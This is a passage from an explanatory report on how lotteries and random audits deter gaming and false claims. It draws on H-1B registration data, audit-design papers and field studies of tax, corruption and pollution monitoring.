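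|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 274,237 | 253,331 | 13,443 | 18 | 45.2% |
| 2022 | 308,613 | 235,720 | 25,654 | 41 | 41.3% |
| 2023 | 483,927 | 357,222 | 49,739 | 83 | 26.4% |

In the 2023 draw, 85 percent of workers with five or more registrations won, as did 97 percent of those with ten or more. DHS's counts also imply that 41 percent of workers with exactly two registrations won, 55 percent of those with three, and 66 percent of those with four. The repeated-tries formula gives the same figures for two, three and four registrations if each registration has a 23.5 percent chance of winning.

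Most of the drop in the last column since 2021 came from the larger number of workers. If every worker had counted once in 2023 and the same number had won, everyone's chance would have been 30.4 percent. Multiple registrations therefore lowered the chance of a worker with only one by about four percentage points.

Some of the patterns were hard to explain by several employers sincerely wanting the same worker, which DHS acknowledges can happen. In 2023, 13 companies each registered between 526 and 563 workers, nearly all of whom were also registered by at least one other company in the group. These workers averaged more than 14 registrations each. Each company had between 175 and 212 winning registrations and then filed between 4 and 11 petitions. Across the whole lottery, employers filed petitions for 89 percent of winning registrations when the worker had only one, and for 30 percent when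 the worker had more than one.

Before the 2023 draw, DHS started requiring employers to certify that they had not worked with others to raise a worker's chances unfairly, but the number of workers with multiple registrations still nearly doubled that year. For 2024, there were 780,884 registrations. *Changes to Broken H-1B Lottery Registration System* (2023), by the law firm Lippes Mathias, reports that 408,891 of them were for workers with more than one. One worker told the firm that 12 companies had registered him, though he knew about only seven.

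DHS's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the lottery to select workers instead of registrations. Each worker now enters once, and if the worker is selected, every employer that registered them may file a petition. An employer can no longer improve a worker's odds by recruiting other companies to register them too, and a worker with several real offers can choose among them after being selected.

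Gujarat Samachar's *US data shows 26.9% drop in H1-B visa registrations* (2026) gives the official counts after the change as 470,342 eligible registrations for 2025 and 343,981 for 2026. These counts are only roughly comparable with 780,884, which includes ineligible registrations. The new draw was not the only cause of the decline. The registration fee also rose from $10 to $215, and the law firm Adams and Reese says in *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* that this made employers more selective.

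The government has since brought multiple entries back in another form. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, a worker gets one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for the same occupation and area. If one entry gives a 20 percent chance, four give about 59 percent. Employers can now improve their odds by offering higher wages, as DHS intends. They could also game the rule by listing the job under a lower-paid occupation or location, so that the same salary counts as a higher level. DHS therefore requires the petition to match the registration and may deny petitions that don't. It will also scrutinize employers that later try to move the worker to a lower wage level.

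DHS could have removed chance altogether by ranking workers by salary. Some commenters cited research suggesting that this would raise the median H-1B salary by 52 percent, compared with 3 percent under the weighted draw. DHS refused because ranking would favor certain professions and expensive cities, and it wanted to keep the visa open to workers at all wage levels.

SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* reports that 17.7 percent of winning registrations in the first weighted draw, for fiscal 2027, were at the lowest wage level. Registrations fell by another 38.5 percent, to 211,600. Weighting may not have been the main reason, since the law firm Fredrikson had explained before the draw that some winning employers would also face a new $100,000 fee.

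### Limiting the number of draws

The simplest remedy is to allow each person one draw per period, but short periods weaken the limit. A worker with a 30 percent chance each year has a 66 percent chance of winning at least once in three years, and a lender that offered a new draw every week would hardly limit anyone. Longer periods are harder on people who lose the draw and need the money soon.

A lottery that gives each person one chance also needs a reliable way to tell people apart. Employers could once register a worker for the H-1B lottery without giving a passport number. DHS proposed to require one. It initially refused to exempt stateless people because it could not check a claim of statelessness at registration, and someone might be registered once with a passport and once without. People listed as having no nationality received only 89 of the nearly two million H-1B visas issued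 between 2010 and 2022. In the final rule, DHS accepted other valid travel documents for people who cannot get a passport. A worker with two passports may use only one.

Another option is to give each person one fixed draw, so that retrying returns the same result. A lender could compute a number between 0 and 1 from an applicant's identity number and a secret key, then approve the loan if that number is below the published chance of approval at the applicant's score. Across all applicants, the odds still match the published chances, but someone with an unlucky number keeps it until the lender changes the key. If many lenders used the same key, the same people would be unlucky at all of them. Applicants would also need proof that the lender hadn't picked the key to favor someone.

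A fixed draw can also reveal information. Carlini and colleagues advise that any secret a defense relies on should be easy to replace and impossible to discover by querying the system. Fresh randomness meets both conditions, but a fixed random value may fail the second. On the earlier ramp, a fixed draw gives each applicant a personal cutoff of 49, 50 or 51. An applicant refused at 49 learns that their cutoff is 50 or 51. Raising the score by one point still costs a third of the loan's value but now brings a one-in-two chance of approval, so it is worth doing. If that fails, one more point guarantees the loan. With free reapplications, unqualified applicants at both 48 and 49 can profitably keep raising their scores and reapplying until they are approved, and the lender makes as many mistakes, on average, as if it had announced the cutoff in advance. The lender can prevent this by holding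 applicants to their first score for the whole period, but then someone who pays off a debt has to wait for the improvement to count.

Entry fees discourage extra tries without banning them. At the 2023 odds, a worker's tenth H-1B registration added about two percentage points to their chance. At $10, that registration was worth buying if the employer valued the visa at more than about $500. At $215, the employer would have to value the visa at more than about $10,000, and many would probably still pay the fee. A fee high enough to stop them would also burden employers that register each worker once, especially small ones.

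When draws are unlimited, people with the money, time or contacts to keep trying have an advantage. The 83 registrations for one worker in 2023 cost $830 in fees and would cost $17,845 at the new rate. Only employers could register, so a worker who wanted extra chances needed several companies willing to take part. These extra registrations lowered the odds for workers with one real offer.

When each application gets its own draw, instead of each person, an applicant may be able to get another draw by submitting a slightly edited copy. A funding agency that draws lots among grant proposals could treat proposals with nearly the same content as a single entry, but it would have to decide how much similarity to allow. A strict limit would block researchers who had revised their work in good faith, while a loose one would let others submit several thinly disguised copies. DHS faced a similar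 problem when it proposed to stop related companies from registering the same worker without a legitimate business need. It left that ban out of the 2024 rule, reasoning that duplicate registrations should no longer improve anyone's chances once each worker had only one entry.

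## How a random audit deters false reports

Repeated tries help applicants when each one brings a new chance of acceptance, but under random audits each false report also adds a chance of being caught. If a lender audits one application in five, someone who submits five false ones has a 67 percent chance of at least one audit. Audits also spare qualified applicants most of the risk of being rejected by a lottery near the cutoff, because the lender can accept everyone whose claims clear the cutoff and check a random share of those claims.

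### The deterrence inequality

Lying does not pay if

p × L ≥ G,

where p is the audit probability, L is what the liar loses if an audit exposes the lie, and G is what the lie gains if nobody checks. Icard's driver made the same calculation at the stop sign, and the economist Gary Becker applied it to law enforcement in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*.

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) analyze the case in which a lie carries no penalty unless an audit catches it. Acceptance is worth 1, and a liar who fails an audit loses it and pays a fine c, so L is 1 + c. An applicant then gains 1 − (1 + c)p on average by lying, and the lender must audit with a probability of at least 1/(1 + c) to make lying unprofitable. With no fine, it would have to audit everyone. A fine equal to the loan's value lowers the rate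 to one in two, and a fine four times that size lowers it to one in five.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) reviews the economics of *costly state verification*, which studies when it is worth paying to check a claim and goes back to a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend. The timing of the audit affects L, the amount a liar loses if caught. An organization that checks before handing over a benefit can withhold it from a liar, but one that checks afterward may recover only part of it. If a charity gives away equipment and can take back only half its value, L is 0.5 and G, the gain from lying, is 1, so even auditing every recipient would not deter lying.

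Dai and colleagues show that future allocations can replace fines. In their model, a planner gives one item per round to one of several people, does not know how much each of them usually values it, and cannot charge or fine anyone. The planner audits some of the winners and punishes exaggeration in later rounds. The number of audits needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the limit roughly doubles between 1,000 rounds and a million. The total loss from giving items to the wrong people stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The method works only when people expect to come back, so it would not suit a one-time loan.

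### Why a fixed schedule fails

An *inspection game* is a contest between an inspector with limited resources and someone who may break the rules. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey uses in arms control, insurance and environmental surveillance. Suppose an inspector can visit a factory in January or February, but not both. The factory gains 1 by dumping waste in a month when the inspector is away and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector always comes in the same month, the factory dumps in the other month and is certain to gain 1.

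A fair coin is better than a fixed schedule but not the best choice, because the factory can see whether the inspector came in January. After a January visit, dumping in February is safe, so a factory that waits has a one in two chance of gaining 1. A formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) puts the best chance of a January visit at one in three. Dumping in January then succeeds two times in three and fails one time in three, for an average gain of 1/3. Waiting gains 1 only after a January visit, so its average gain is also 1/3. No other schedule limits the factory to a smaller average gain.

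As von Stengel explains, the inspector would rather save the visit if the factory obeys the law and use it if the factory doesn't. The factory would rather obey if a visit is coming and dump if it isn't. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the other's best response would give it a reason to change. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side randomizes with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options.

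By the same logic, if a lender cannot commit to an audit rate, a higher fine leads to fewer audits but does not reduce the share of claims that are false. Suppose an applicant gains 1 from a false claim but loses 5 if an audit exposes it. Applicants are then indifferent between honest and false claims when the lender audits 20 percent of claims. If each audit costs the lender $100 and saves $2,000 when the claim is false, the lender is indifferent to auditing when 5 percent of claims are false. In equilibrium, the lender therefore audits 20 percent of claims and 5 percent are false. Raising the fine changes only the audit rate, because the share of false claims depends only on the lender's costs and savings.

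A lender can remove this problem by committing to audit slightly more than 20 percent of claims, which makes every lie unprofitable. Avenhaus and colleagues call this *leadership*, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and is bound by it. In von Stengel's model, a committed inspector can inspect with the same probabilities as before, and the other side obeys the law as long as any inspections remain. As with a lottery near the cutoff, the commitment is hard to keep, because once nobody lies, every audit costs the lender $100 and finds nothing.

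### Designing the score and the audits together

So far the lender's scoring rule has been fixed. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) let the lender choose both the weight of each feature in the score and the audit rate for each feature that people can fake.

In their main example, a rejected applicant needs one more point. The cheapest honest way to get it is to earn a credential, which costs 0.6. Actually raising their income costs 0.8, while faking income costs 0.3 and faking a self-reported asset figure costs 0.2. The loan is worth 1, and a liar who fails an audit loses it and pays a penalty of 1, so the total loss L is 2. The expected cost of a fake is therefore its direct cost plus 2p.

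| Audit rate for both features | Price of faking income | Price of faking assets | Applicant's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.2 | Fake assets |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Fake assets |
| 15% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Fake assets |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 | Fake assets or earn the credential |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | Earn the credential |

The audit rate needed to deter each fake depends on how much the applicant saves by faking instead of getting the credential. Faking income saves 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the lender needs 2p ≥ 0.3, or an audit rate of at least 15 percent. Faking assets saves more, 0.4, so it requires a rate of at least 20 percent. The lender has to audit both features, because if it audited only assets, the applicant would fake income instead.

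These rates assume that the applicant has an honest way to improve. Without one, the only alternative to faking is no loan. Faking income then gains 0.7 and faking assets gains 0.8, so the audit rates needed to deter them rise to 35 and 40 percent. Audits at those rates keep this applicant out without making them more creditworthy.

The scoring rule affects how much auditing the lender needs. If the lender doubled the weight on assets and the applicant still fell one point short, a lie half as large would close the gap at a cost of 0.1. Faking assets would then save 0.5, and the deterrence point would rise to 25 percent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call these savings *rents*. They prove that when costs rise in proportion to the size of the change, the scoring rule affects the audit problem only through the rents it creates. A lender can therefore work out the best audit rates for each rule,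 then choose the best combination of rule and rates.

Audits can also make an informative but easily faked feature worth keeping. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants are qualified and have the feature's highest possible value, while the other 60 have a value of zero and can fake the highest for 0.2. Without audits, all 60 fake it and the feature becomes useless. A lottery can stop the faking only if it accepts applicants with the highest value at most 20 percent of the time, so it accepts at most 8 of the 40 qualified applicants on average. If L is 2, auditing 40 percent of applicants with the highest value also stops the faking. The lender can then accept all 40 qualified applicants after about 16 audits, provided the audits make no mistakes.

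Audits have an advantage over a lottery only if the measure has a maximum. Without one, the lender could raise the cutoff instead, as in the earlier example with the cutoff of 52. Audits also help little when the feature poorly predicts who will repay.

Some faking may remain even under the best audit policy, because people differ in how much they lose when an audit exposes them. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them from people who would save 0.4 by faking and whose losses if exposed are spread evenly from 1 to 4. Auditing 25 percent of all applications deters the 80 people who would lose at least 1.6. To deter the other 20, the lender must audit 40 percent, which means 150 more audits. If stopping one faker is worth the cost of five audits, the best rate is about 26 percent, and about 18 people still fake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that remaining fraud does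 not prove that a lender's audits have failed.

Their deterrence points assume that an audit is as likely to expose a small lie as a large one. If small lies are harder to detect, applicants may spread a lie over several features. For example, if a lender has a 40 percent chance of discovering one large lie and a 10 percent chance of discovering a lie half that size, it has only a 19 percent chance of discovering at least one of two half-sized lies.

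The model also assumes that the lender publishes its audit rates. If applicants who can't see the rates guess no higher than the true ones, as Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume, hiding the rates would not deter more lying for the same number of audits. Secrecy could help if applicants overestimated the rates or particularly disliked not knowing them.

### False accusations and harsh penalties

An audit may wrongly flag an honest applicant whose documents are missing or whose records contain an error, so more auditing can do harm beyond its cost. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when audits make such mistakes, accuracy and welfare can both peak at the lowest audit rate that deters faking.

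Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, a loan is worth 1, faking costs an unqualified applicant 0.2, and anyone flagged by an audit loses 6 in total. Audits wrongly flag 22 percent of the honest people they check. Faking stops paying when the audit rate p reaches 13.3 percent, because the expected loss from audits, 6p, then equals the 0.8 an applicant would gain by faking without audits. With no audits, the lender accepts everyone and is right half the time. Just below 13.3 percent, it catches some fakers and is right 55 percent of the time. At 13.3 percent, nobody fakes and the lender is right 98.5 percent of the time.

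Above that rate, no fakers are left to deter, so more audits only flag more honest people. Accuracy drops to 92 percent at an audit rate of 75 percent. Just above 75 percent, qualified people stop applying because the expected loss from a false accusation exceeds the value of the loan, and accuracy falls back to 50 percent.

The jump is this sharp because every unqualified applicant has the same faking cost. When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti simulated 12,000 applicants with different costs, the best audit rates were much higher, at about 80 percent for the lender and 75 percent for society. The lender's best rate was higher than society's because the lender did not count the harm to people it falsely accused.

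The lender's preference reverses when it can also choose the penalty. Deterrence depends only on p × L, so halving the audits and doubling the loss changes no one's decision to lie. A private firm that audits less saves money and loses fewer good customers to false flags. It does not bear the suffering of the people it wrongly accuses, so it picks the harshest penalty the law allows and audits as rarely as it can while still deterring lies. A social planner who counts this suffering would choose milder penalties and more frequent audits.

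In another of their simulations, faking gains up to 0.85, the loss L can be at most 8, and an audit wrongly flags 16 percent of the honest people it checks. The firm sets L at 8 and audits 11 percent of applicants, while under Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula the planner sets L at about 4.8 and audits 18 percent. The firm falsely accuses 1.7 percent of honest applicants and the planner 2.9 percent, but the firm's policy causes about two thirds more total harm because, in this model, the harm to each accused person grows with the square of L.

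In this formula, the planner's choice of L does not depend on how much people gain by faking. If that gain rises, the planner should audit more often and keep the penalty the same.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, reach a different conclusion about penalties. They prove that raising penalties can only improve the outcome for both the organization and society, because the organization can then save money by cutting its audits in proportion. Their audits never flag an honest person, so nobody innocent pays the higher penalty. But Das and colleagues start from the worry that AI systems may cut off thousands of eligible people from benefits on suspicion of fraud. For a system that makes such mistakes, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's advice is safer.

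### When to audit everyone at the same rate

Equal audit rates are best when every successful lie brings the same reward and the same penalty. A loan decision with a fixed cutoff fits this description because any lie that clears the cutoff gets the same loan. If the lender audited some kinds of claims less than others, liars would make those claims. Estornell and colleagues prove that the incentive to lie is smallest when every suspicious accepted claim has the same probability of being audited.

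A claim is suspicious if it might be false and the truth might have led to a refusal. The lender should not audit claims that its own records prove true, and should always audit claims that those records prove false. Sorting claims this way can be computationally hard when the features are related in complicated ways, but once the lender has done it, the audit rule is simple.

Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) find in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* that equal audit rates remain best when applicants can improve honestly instead of lying. This holds both for a lender seeking profit and for an agency that wants as many people as possible to improve. If lying is free, improvement costs 0.6 and being caught costs 2, the lender needs an audit rate of 30 percent to deter lying. A subsidy of 0.2 toward the cost of improvement lowers the required rate to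 20 percent. The paper shows that even a profit-seeking lender may want to spend a considerable part of its audit budget on such subsidies.

Audit rates should differ when some lies are worth more than others. In Das and colleagues' model, people claim one of several payments, and the audit probability for claim k is

pₖ = (payment for k − u) / (penalty for k),

where u is what a liar can expect to end up with. This formula leaves every audited lie equally attractive. Suppose a benefit agency pays 1, 2 or 3 depending on need, and someone who fails an audit loses 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5, including the payment. To keep people who are entitled to 1 from claiming more, the agency sets u at 1. It then audits 29 percent of claims for 2 and 44 percent of claims for 3, and never audits claims for 1. With a single rate of 29 percent, a false claim for 3 would still bring 1.7 on average. A single rate of 44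 percent would deter every lie but waste audits on the claims for 2.

The agency should set its audit rates slightly above these thresholds, because at the exact threshold people are indifferent and may all lie. In a two-payment example from Das and colleagues, the threshold is 25 percent, and the agency's payoff rises from about 0.25 just below it to almost 1.9 just above it. The agency gains no further advantage by waiting to see how many people make each claim before setting the rates when it pays for each audit and penalties do not rise by a larger percentage than payments do.

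Deterring every lie may not be worthwhile. Das and colleagues find that when most people are entitled to the highest payment, letting everyone claim it can be cheaper than auditing the many honest claims. An agency that considers claimants' welfare as well as its own budget tolerates more false claims, because the money that liars receive is not a loss to society.

It is sometimes better to target smaller frauds first. Suppose 100 people could each save up to 0.2 by faking their income, and 10 others could each save 0.8 by faking their assets. If anyone caught loses 2, auditing 10 percent of income claims deters all 100, while deterring the other 10 requires auditing 40 percent of asset claims. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti advise raising the audit rate wherever the next increase deters the most harm for its cost.

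This advice is harder to apply when the same person can fake several features. Auditing assets is then useful only if the lender also audits income, so the lender has to choose combinations of features. With many features and a fixed number of audits, finding the best combination is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. There is an efficient method if the lender can buy as many audits as it wants at a set price and cares only about deterrence.

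Competition for a fixed number of places also makes the problem harder, because the value of a lie then depends on what everyone else reports. Estornell and colleagues show that finding the best audit rates is again NP-hard. But auditing all k winners at the same rate guarantees honesty if (1 + c)B is at least k, where B is the number of audits and c is the fine divided by the value of a place. With 20 places and a fine worth four times a place, four audits are enough.

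A fixed number of audits creates a different danger when the lender can accept any number of applicants. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants qualify, exposure costs a liar 4 times the loan's value, and the lender can audit 10 people. Lying becomes unprofitable at an audit rate of 25 percent. If everyone else is honest, a lone liar is one of 31 people above the cutoff and faces a 32 percent chance of an audit, so lying is unprofitable. But if all 70 unqualified applicants lie, the 10 audits cover only 10 percent of claims, and each liar gains. Both outcomes are stable, but Estornell and colleagues analyze only the one in which everyone else is honest.

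Das and colleagues plan for the worst stable outcome. By their formula, universal lying remains possible in this example unless the lender can carry out more than 25 audits. The lender would rarely need all of that capacity, since auditing just over a quarter of 30 honest claims takes only about eight. The rest lets it keep its promised audit rate if false claims surge.

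## What tax, pollution and government audits show about random selection

In theory, people stop lying once the expected loss from an audit exceeds the gain from lying. Field studies of taxpayers, mayors and factories only partly support this. A higher chance of an audit usually reduces cheating, but weak penalties limit the effect, and some people switch to kinds of cheating that auditors don't look for. Random selection is also a poor way to catch the worst offenders, although it works very well for estimating how many offenders there are.

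### Raising the chance of an audit

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves, warning them that they had either a 50 or a 100 percent chance of being audited.

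The first round of audits found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks report to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Past audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, and letters threatening a guaranteed audit had the larger effect. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that employers and banks report. This fits the theory, because the authority will notice a false salary figure whether or not it audits the return. Random audits are therefore most useful for claims that an organization cannot check against someone else's records.

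In a Brazilian experiment with lower audit odds, the federal audit office told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This temporarily raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) report in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that Zamboni and Litschig found the share of local purchasing processes involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

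The office began its regular program in 2003. It holds public lotteries alongside the national lottery, typically drawing 60 municipalities at a time. It then sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to check a random selection of federally funded projects, and publishes what they find. By February 2015, it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which were drawn more than once.

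Avis and colleagues used these repeat audits to measure how an audit affects later behavior. Corruption was about 8 percent lower in municipalities that had been audited before than in those drawn in the same lotteries for their first audit. In municipalities with local media, corruption also fell by 7.5 percent for each additional neighbor that the office had audited. Counting these effects on neighbors, the researchers estimated that the audits saved about R$567,000 per municipality per year, compared with average federal transfers of R$15 million.

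The 8 percent figure measures the effect of a past audit. It does not capture the deterrent effect of the whole program, because both groups faced the same chance of being drawn. If mayors had known the long-run odds, they would have learned nothing from a past audit about the risk of another. They could work out their chances in any one lottery but did not know how many lotteries the government would hold, so they seem to have judged the risk from their own experience and their neighbors'.

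Publishing the odds would remove this guesswork but might not reduce corruption. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality information about its neighbors' audits, corruption changed little, because some mayors would learn that they had been overestimating the risk. In the same model, raising the audit probability by 10 percent, such as from 20 to 22 percent, had a much larger effect, reducing corruption by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors.

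The program's effects also depended on who stood to lose from an audit. Avis and colleagues attribute 72 percent of the reduction in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and they found that a past audit made later legal action 20 percent more likely. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found much less effect on the officials working under the mayors. In the short run, only management practices improved, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. The evidence on management is mixed, since Avis and colleagues found no reduction in mismanagement.

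### When even a certain audit is not enough

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Villages normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. Before construction began, 283 randomly chosen villages learned that they would definitely be audited.

To measure theft independently of the official audits, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from each finished road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other surveyors collected local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid them. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. The engineers also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost when nobody steals any.

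Guaranteed audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, which was less than a third of the losses, and almost 20 percent of the money was still missing in the audited villages. The audit probability was already 100 percent, so the remaining problem was what happened after an audit. Auditors reported faults in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or improper bidding, and would not have proved theft in court. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so the main threat was auditors reading their findings aloud at a village meeting.

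This threat was stronger where officials had more to lose. In audited villages whose head faced an election within two years, only about 6 percent of the money was estimated to be missing. An organization in the same position as these villages' auditors would gain more from better evidence or firmer penalties than from more audits.

The audits may also have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. Auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages. The average for all households was 30 percent. Olken found some evidence against the alternative explanation that relatives were simply more reliable workers. The pattern resembles that of the loan applicant who fakes income when the lender audits only assets.

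### Checks on a published timetable

Brazilian mayors could not predict when an audit would come. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, some audit reports came out just before elections. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe, cited by Avis and colleagues, found that these reports briefly reduced corruption, but that the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits.

US air pollution monitoring provides a more detailed test of predictability. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of fine particles in the air, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions. To save money, many monitoring sites ran only one day in six, on dates the EPA published before the year began. The average chance of monitoring on a given day was therefore one in six, but anyone with the calendar knew which days would be monitored.

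Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to measure particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on days when the monitors were off. The difference rose to more than 7 percent after months when the county's average exceeded the annual limit, and disappeared when the air was well within the limit.

Several comparisons suggest that the timetable caused the difference. Zou found no such difference around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 sites that followed the same timetable but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 of the one-day-in-six monitors shut down for good, the difference disappeared in those places because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on those days instead of moving them to other days.

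A small difference can change a county's legal status. Suppose a site records an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic meter against a limit of 15, and pollution is 7 percent higher on the other five days. The true average is then

(14.5 + 5 × 15.5) / 6 ≈ 15.3,

so the county passes although its air fails. If the monitoring day were random and secret, a cut on a single day would have only a one-in-six chance of affecting the record. On average, the readings would match the true level, and the county could reliably lower them only by cleaning up its air.

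Local governments may have been responsible for some of the gaming. They can issue air quality warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that the 6,232 warnings he examined were about 10 percent more likely to start on monitored days. By this estimate, the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of them. Industry may have contributed too, since large differences between monitored and unmonitored days were more common in areas with many wood product factories, which often run below capacity and can shift production more easily than power plants.

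Local governments' involvement makes a random timetable harder to use. Technicians have to collect the filters by hand, so local agencies need to know the dates in advance, and some have a reason to pass them on. Zou found no statistically significant difference at sites that ran one day in three, and suggests more frequent monitoring as an alternative, but this costs more. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the one-in-six schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

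More recent evidence is less favorable to the one-in-three schedule. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used satellite data, ground measurements and weather data from 2014 to 2020. Average particle pollution near one-in-three sites was about 9 percent higher on days when the monitors were off. The results for one-in-six sites were inconclusive. In a separate analysis of individual sites, air quality was worse on off days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (36 percent) and better at some others.

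These results do not prove that anyone cheated at a particular site. The EPA disputed them, citing its own analyses, which it did not share with the EPA Office of Inspector General. It still agreed to stop publishing the calendar and did so in December 2024. The schedule is still not random, however. Local agencies receive it, and anyone who sees a technician visit a site that samples every third day can work out the dates that follow. The problem is shrinking as continuous monitoring spreads. Intermittent sites fell from 58 percent of all sites in 2014 to 20 percent by 2023.

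Keeping check dates secret or random won't help if the people being checked can cancel the check. The Inspector General's office found that pollution was also about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off. A timetable can't explain that difference, because those monitors are supposed to run every day. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local agencies shut down monitors when they expected bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They examined more than 1,300 monitors nationwide and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

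An organization that relies on random audits needs to record the audits it drew but did not complete. If a lender draws 100 applications for checking and its staff skip the 20 most awkward, the remaining 80 are no longer a random sample.

### Random visits against inspectors' own choices

Most regulators use judgment, not random selection, to decide what to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what random visits add. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate for some plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the same name.

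An earlier version of the study by Duflo and colleagues reports that plants in the program were more than twice as likely as others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the plants complied only slightly better, and the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those emitting more than five times the legal limit.

The regulator's own choices help explain why. When it chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. It also largely reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters. A random visit therefore usually went to a plant that was unlikely to face such a penalty. In the earlier version, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the program cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one.

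Duflo and colleagues then modeled how the regulator and the plants behave, and used the model to compare targeted inspections with random ones. In the simulation, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment could not test this directly because it added random visits to the usual targeted ones rather than replacing them. The result suggests that a regulator switching entirely to random visits would need about three times as many to achieve the same reduction.

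This is consistent with the earlier result that equal audit rates are best when every lie brings the same reward and the same penalty. Factories differ greatly in how much they pollute and in what an inspection would cost them, so equal rates waste many visits. The study does not show that the regulator targets well. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A predictive model might improve on the inspectors' choices, but the experiment did not test one.

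### Weighted random patrols

A decision-maker can combine targeting with unpredictability by giving riskier cases a higher chance of a check without making any choice certain. Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling patrols this way in 2007, using a program called ARMOR developed by researchers at the University of Southern California. ARMOR randomized the times and places of vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and of patrols with explosives-detection dogs.

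The program models security as a leader-follower game, in which attackers may watch the patrols for weeks before choosing a target. Suppose one patrol must protect two terminals and stops any attack on the one it is guarding. A successful attack would do 3 units of damage at the large terminal and 1 at the small one. If the patrol always guards the large terminal, the attacker strikes the small one and does 1 unit of damage. If the patrol chooses by flipping a fair coin, the attacker strikes the large terminal, where the expected damage is 1.5.

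The best schedule sends the patrol to the large terminal three times in four. The expected damage is then

- 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 at the large terminal, and
- 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 at the small one.

The two targets are equally attractive to the attacker, and watching the patrols does not help. The benefit agency in the earlier example set its audit rates on the same principle.

It is much harder to establish whether such schedules deter attacks than whether audits deter tax evasion. Attacks on airports are so rare that an airport could go years without one even under a bad schedule. The argument for ARMOR therefore rests mainly on the mathematics and on its assumptions about what attackers want and can observe.

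### Keeping a random share of audits

None of the field experiments above used a computer model to choose whom to check. They are still useful evidence about how people would respond to a model that did, because taxpayers and mayors react to the odds of being checked and the penalties, whoever sets them. They are weaker evidence about how accurately a model would choose whom to check, and weaker still about checks on AI systems, which don't face elections or fines.

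Tax authorities have long used statistical scores to decide which returns to audit. They commonly choose most audits by predicted risk and a smaller number at random. Targeted audits recover more money, but random audits reach people the score overlooks and show how common evasion is in the whole population.

Suppose a tax authority receives 10,000 returns, and its model marks 1,000 of them as risky. The authority has enough staff for 500 audits. It audits 400 of the risky returns and 100 of the other 9,000, choosing at random within each group.

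| Group | Returns | Audits | False returns found | Estimated false returns in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as risky | 1,000 | 400 | 240 | 600 |
| Not marked | 9,000 | 100 | 5 | 450 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 245 | 1,050 |

The audits find a problem in 49 percent of the returns they cover, but this says little about taxpayers in general, because the authority chose most of those returns for looking suspicious. To correct for this, it divides each result by the probability that it would audit that return:

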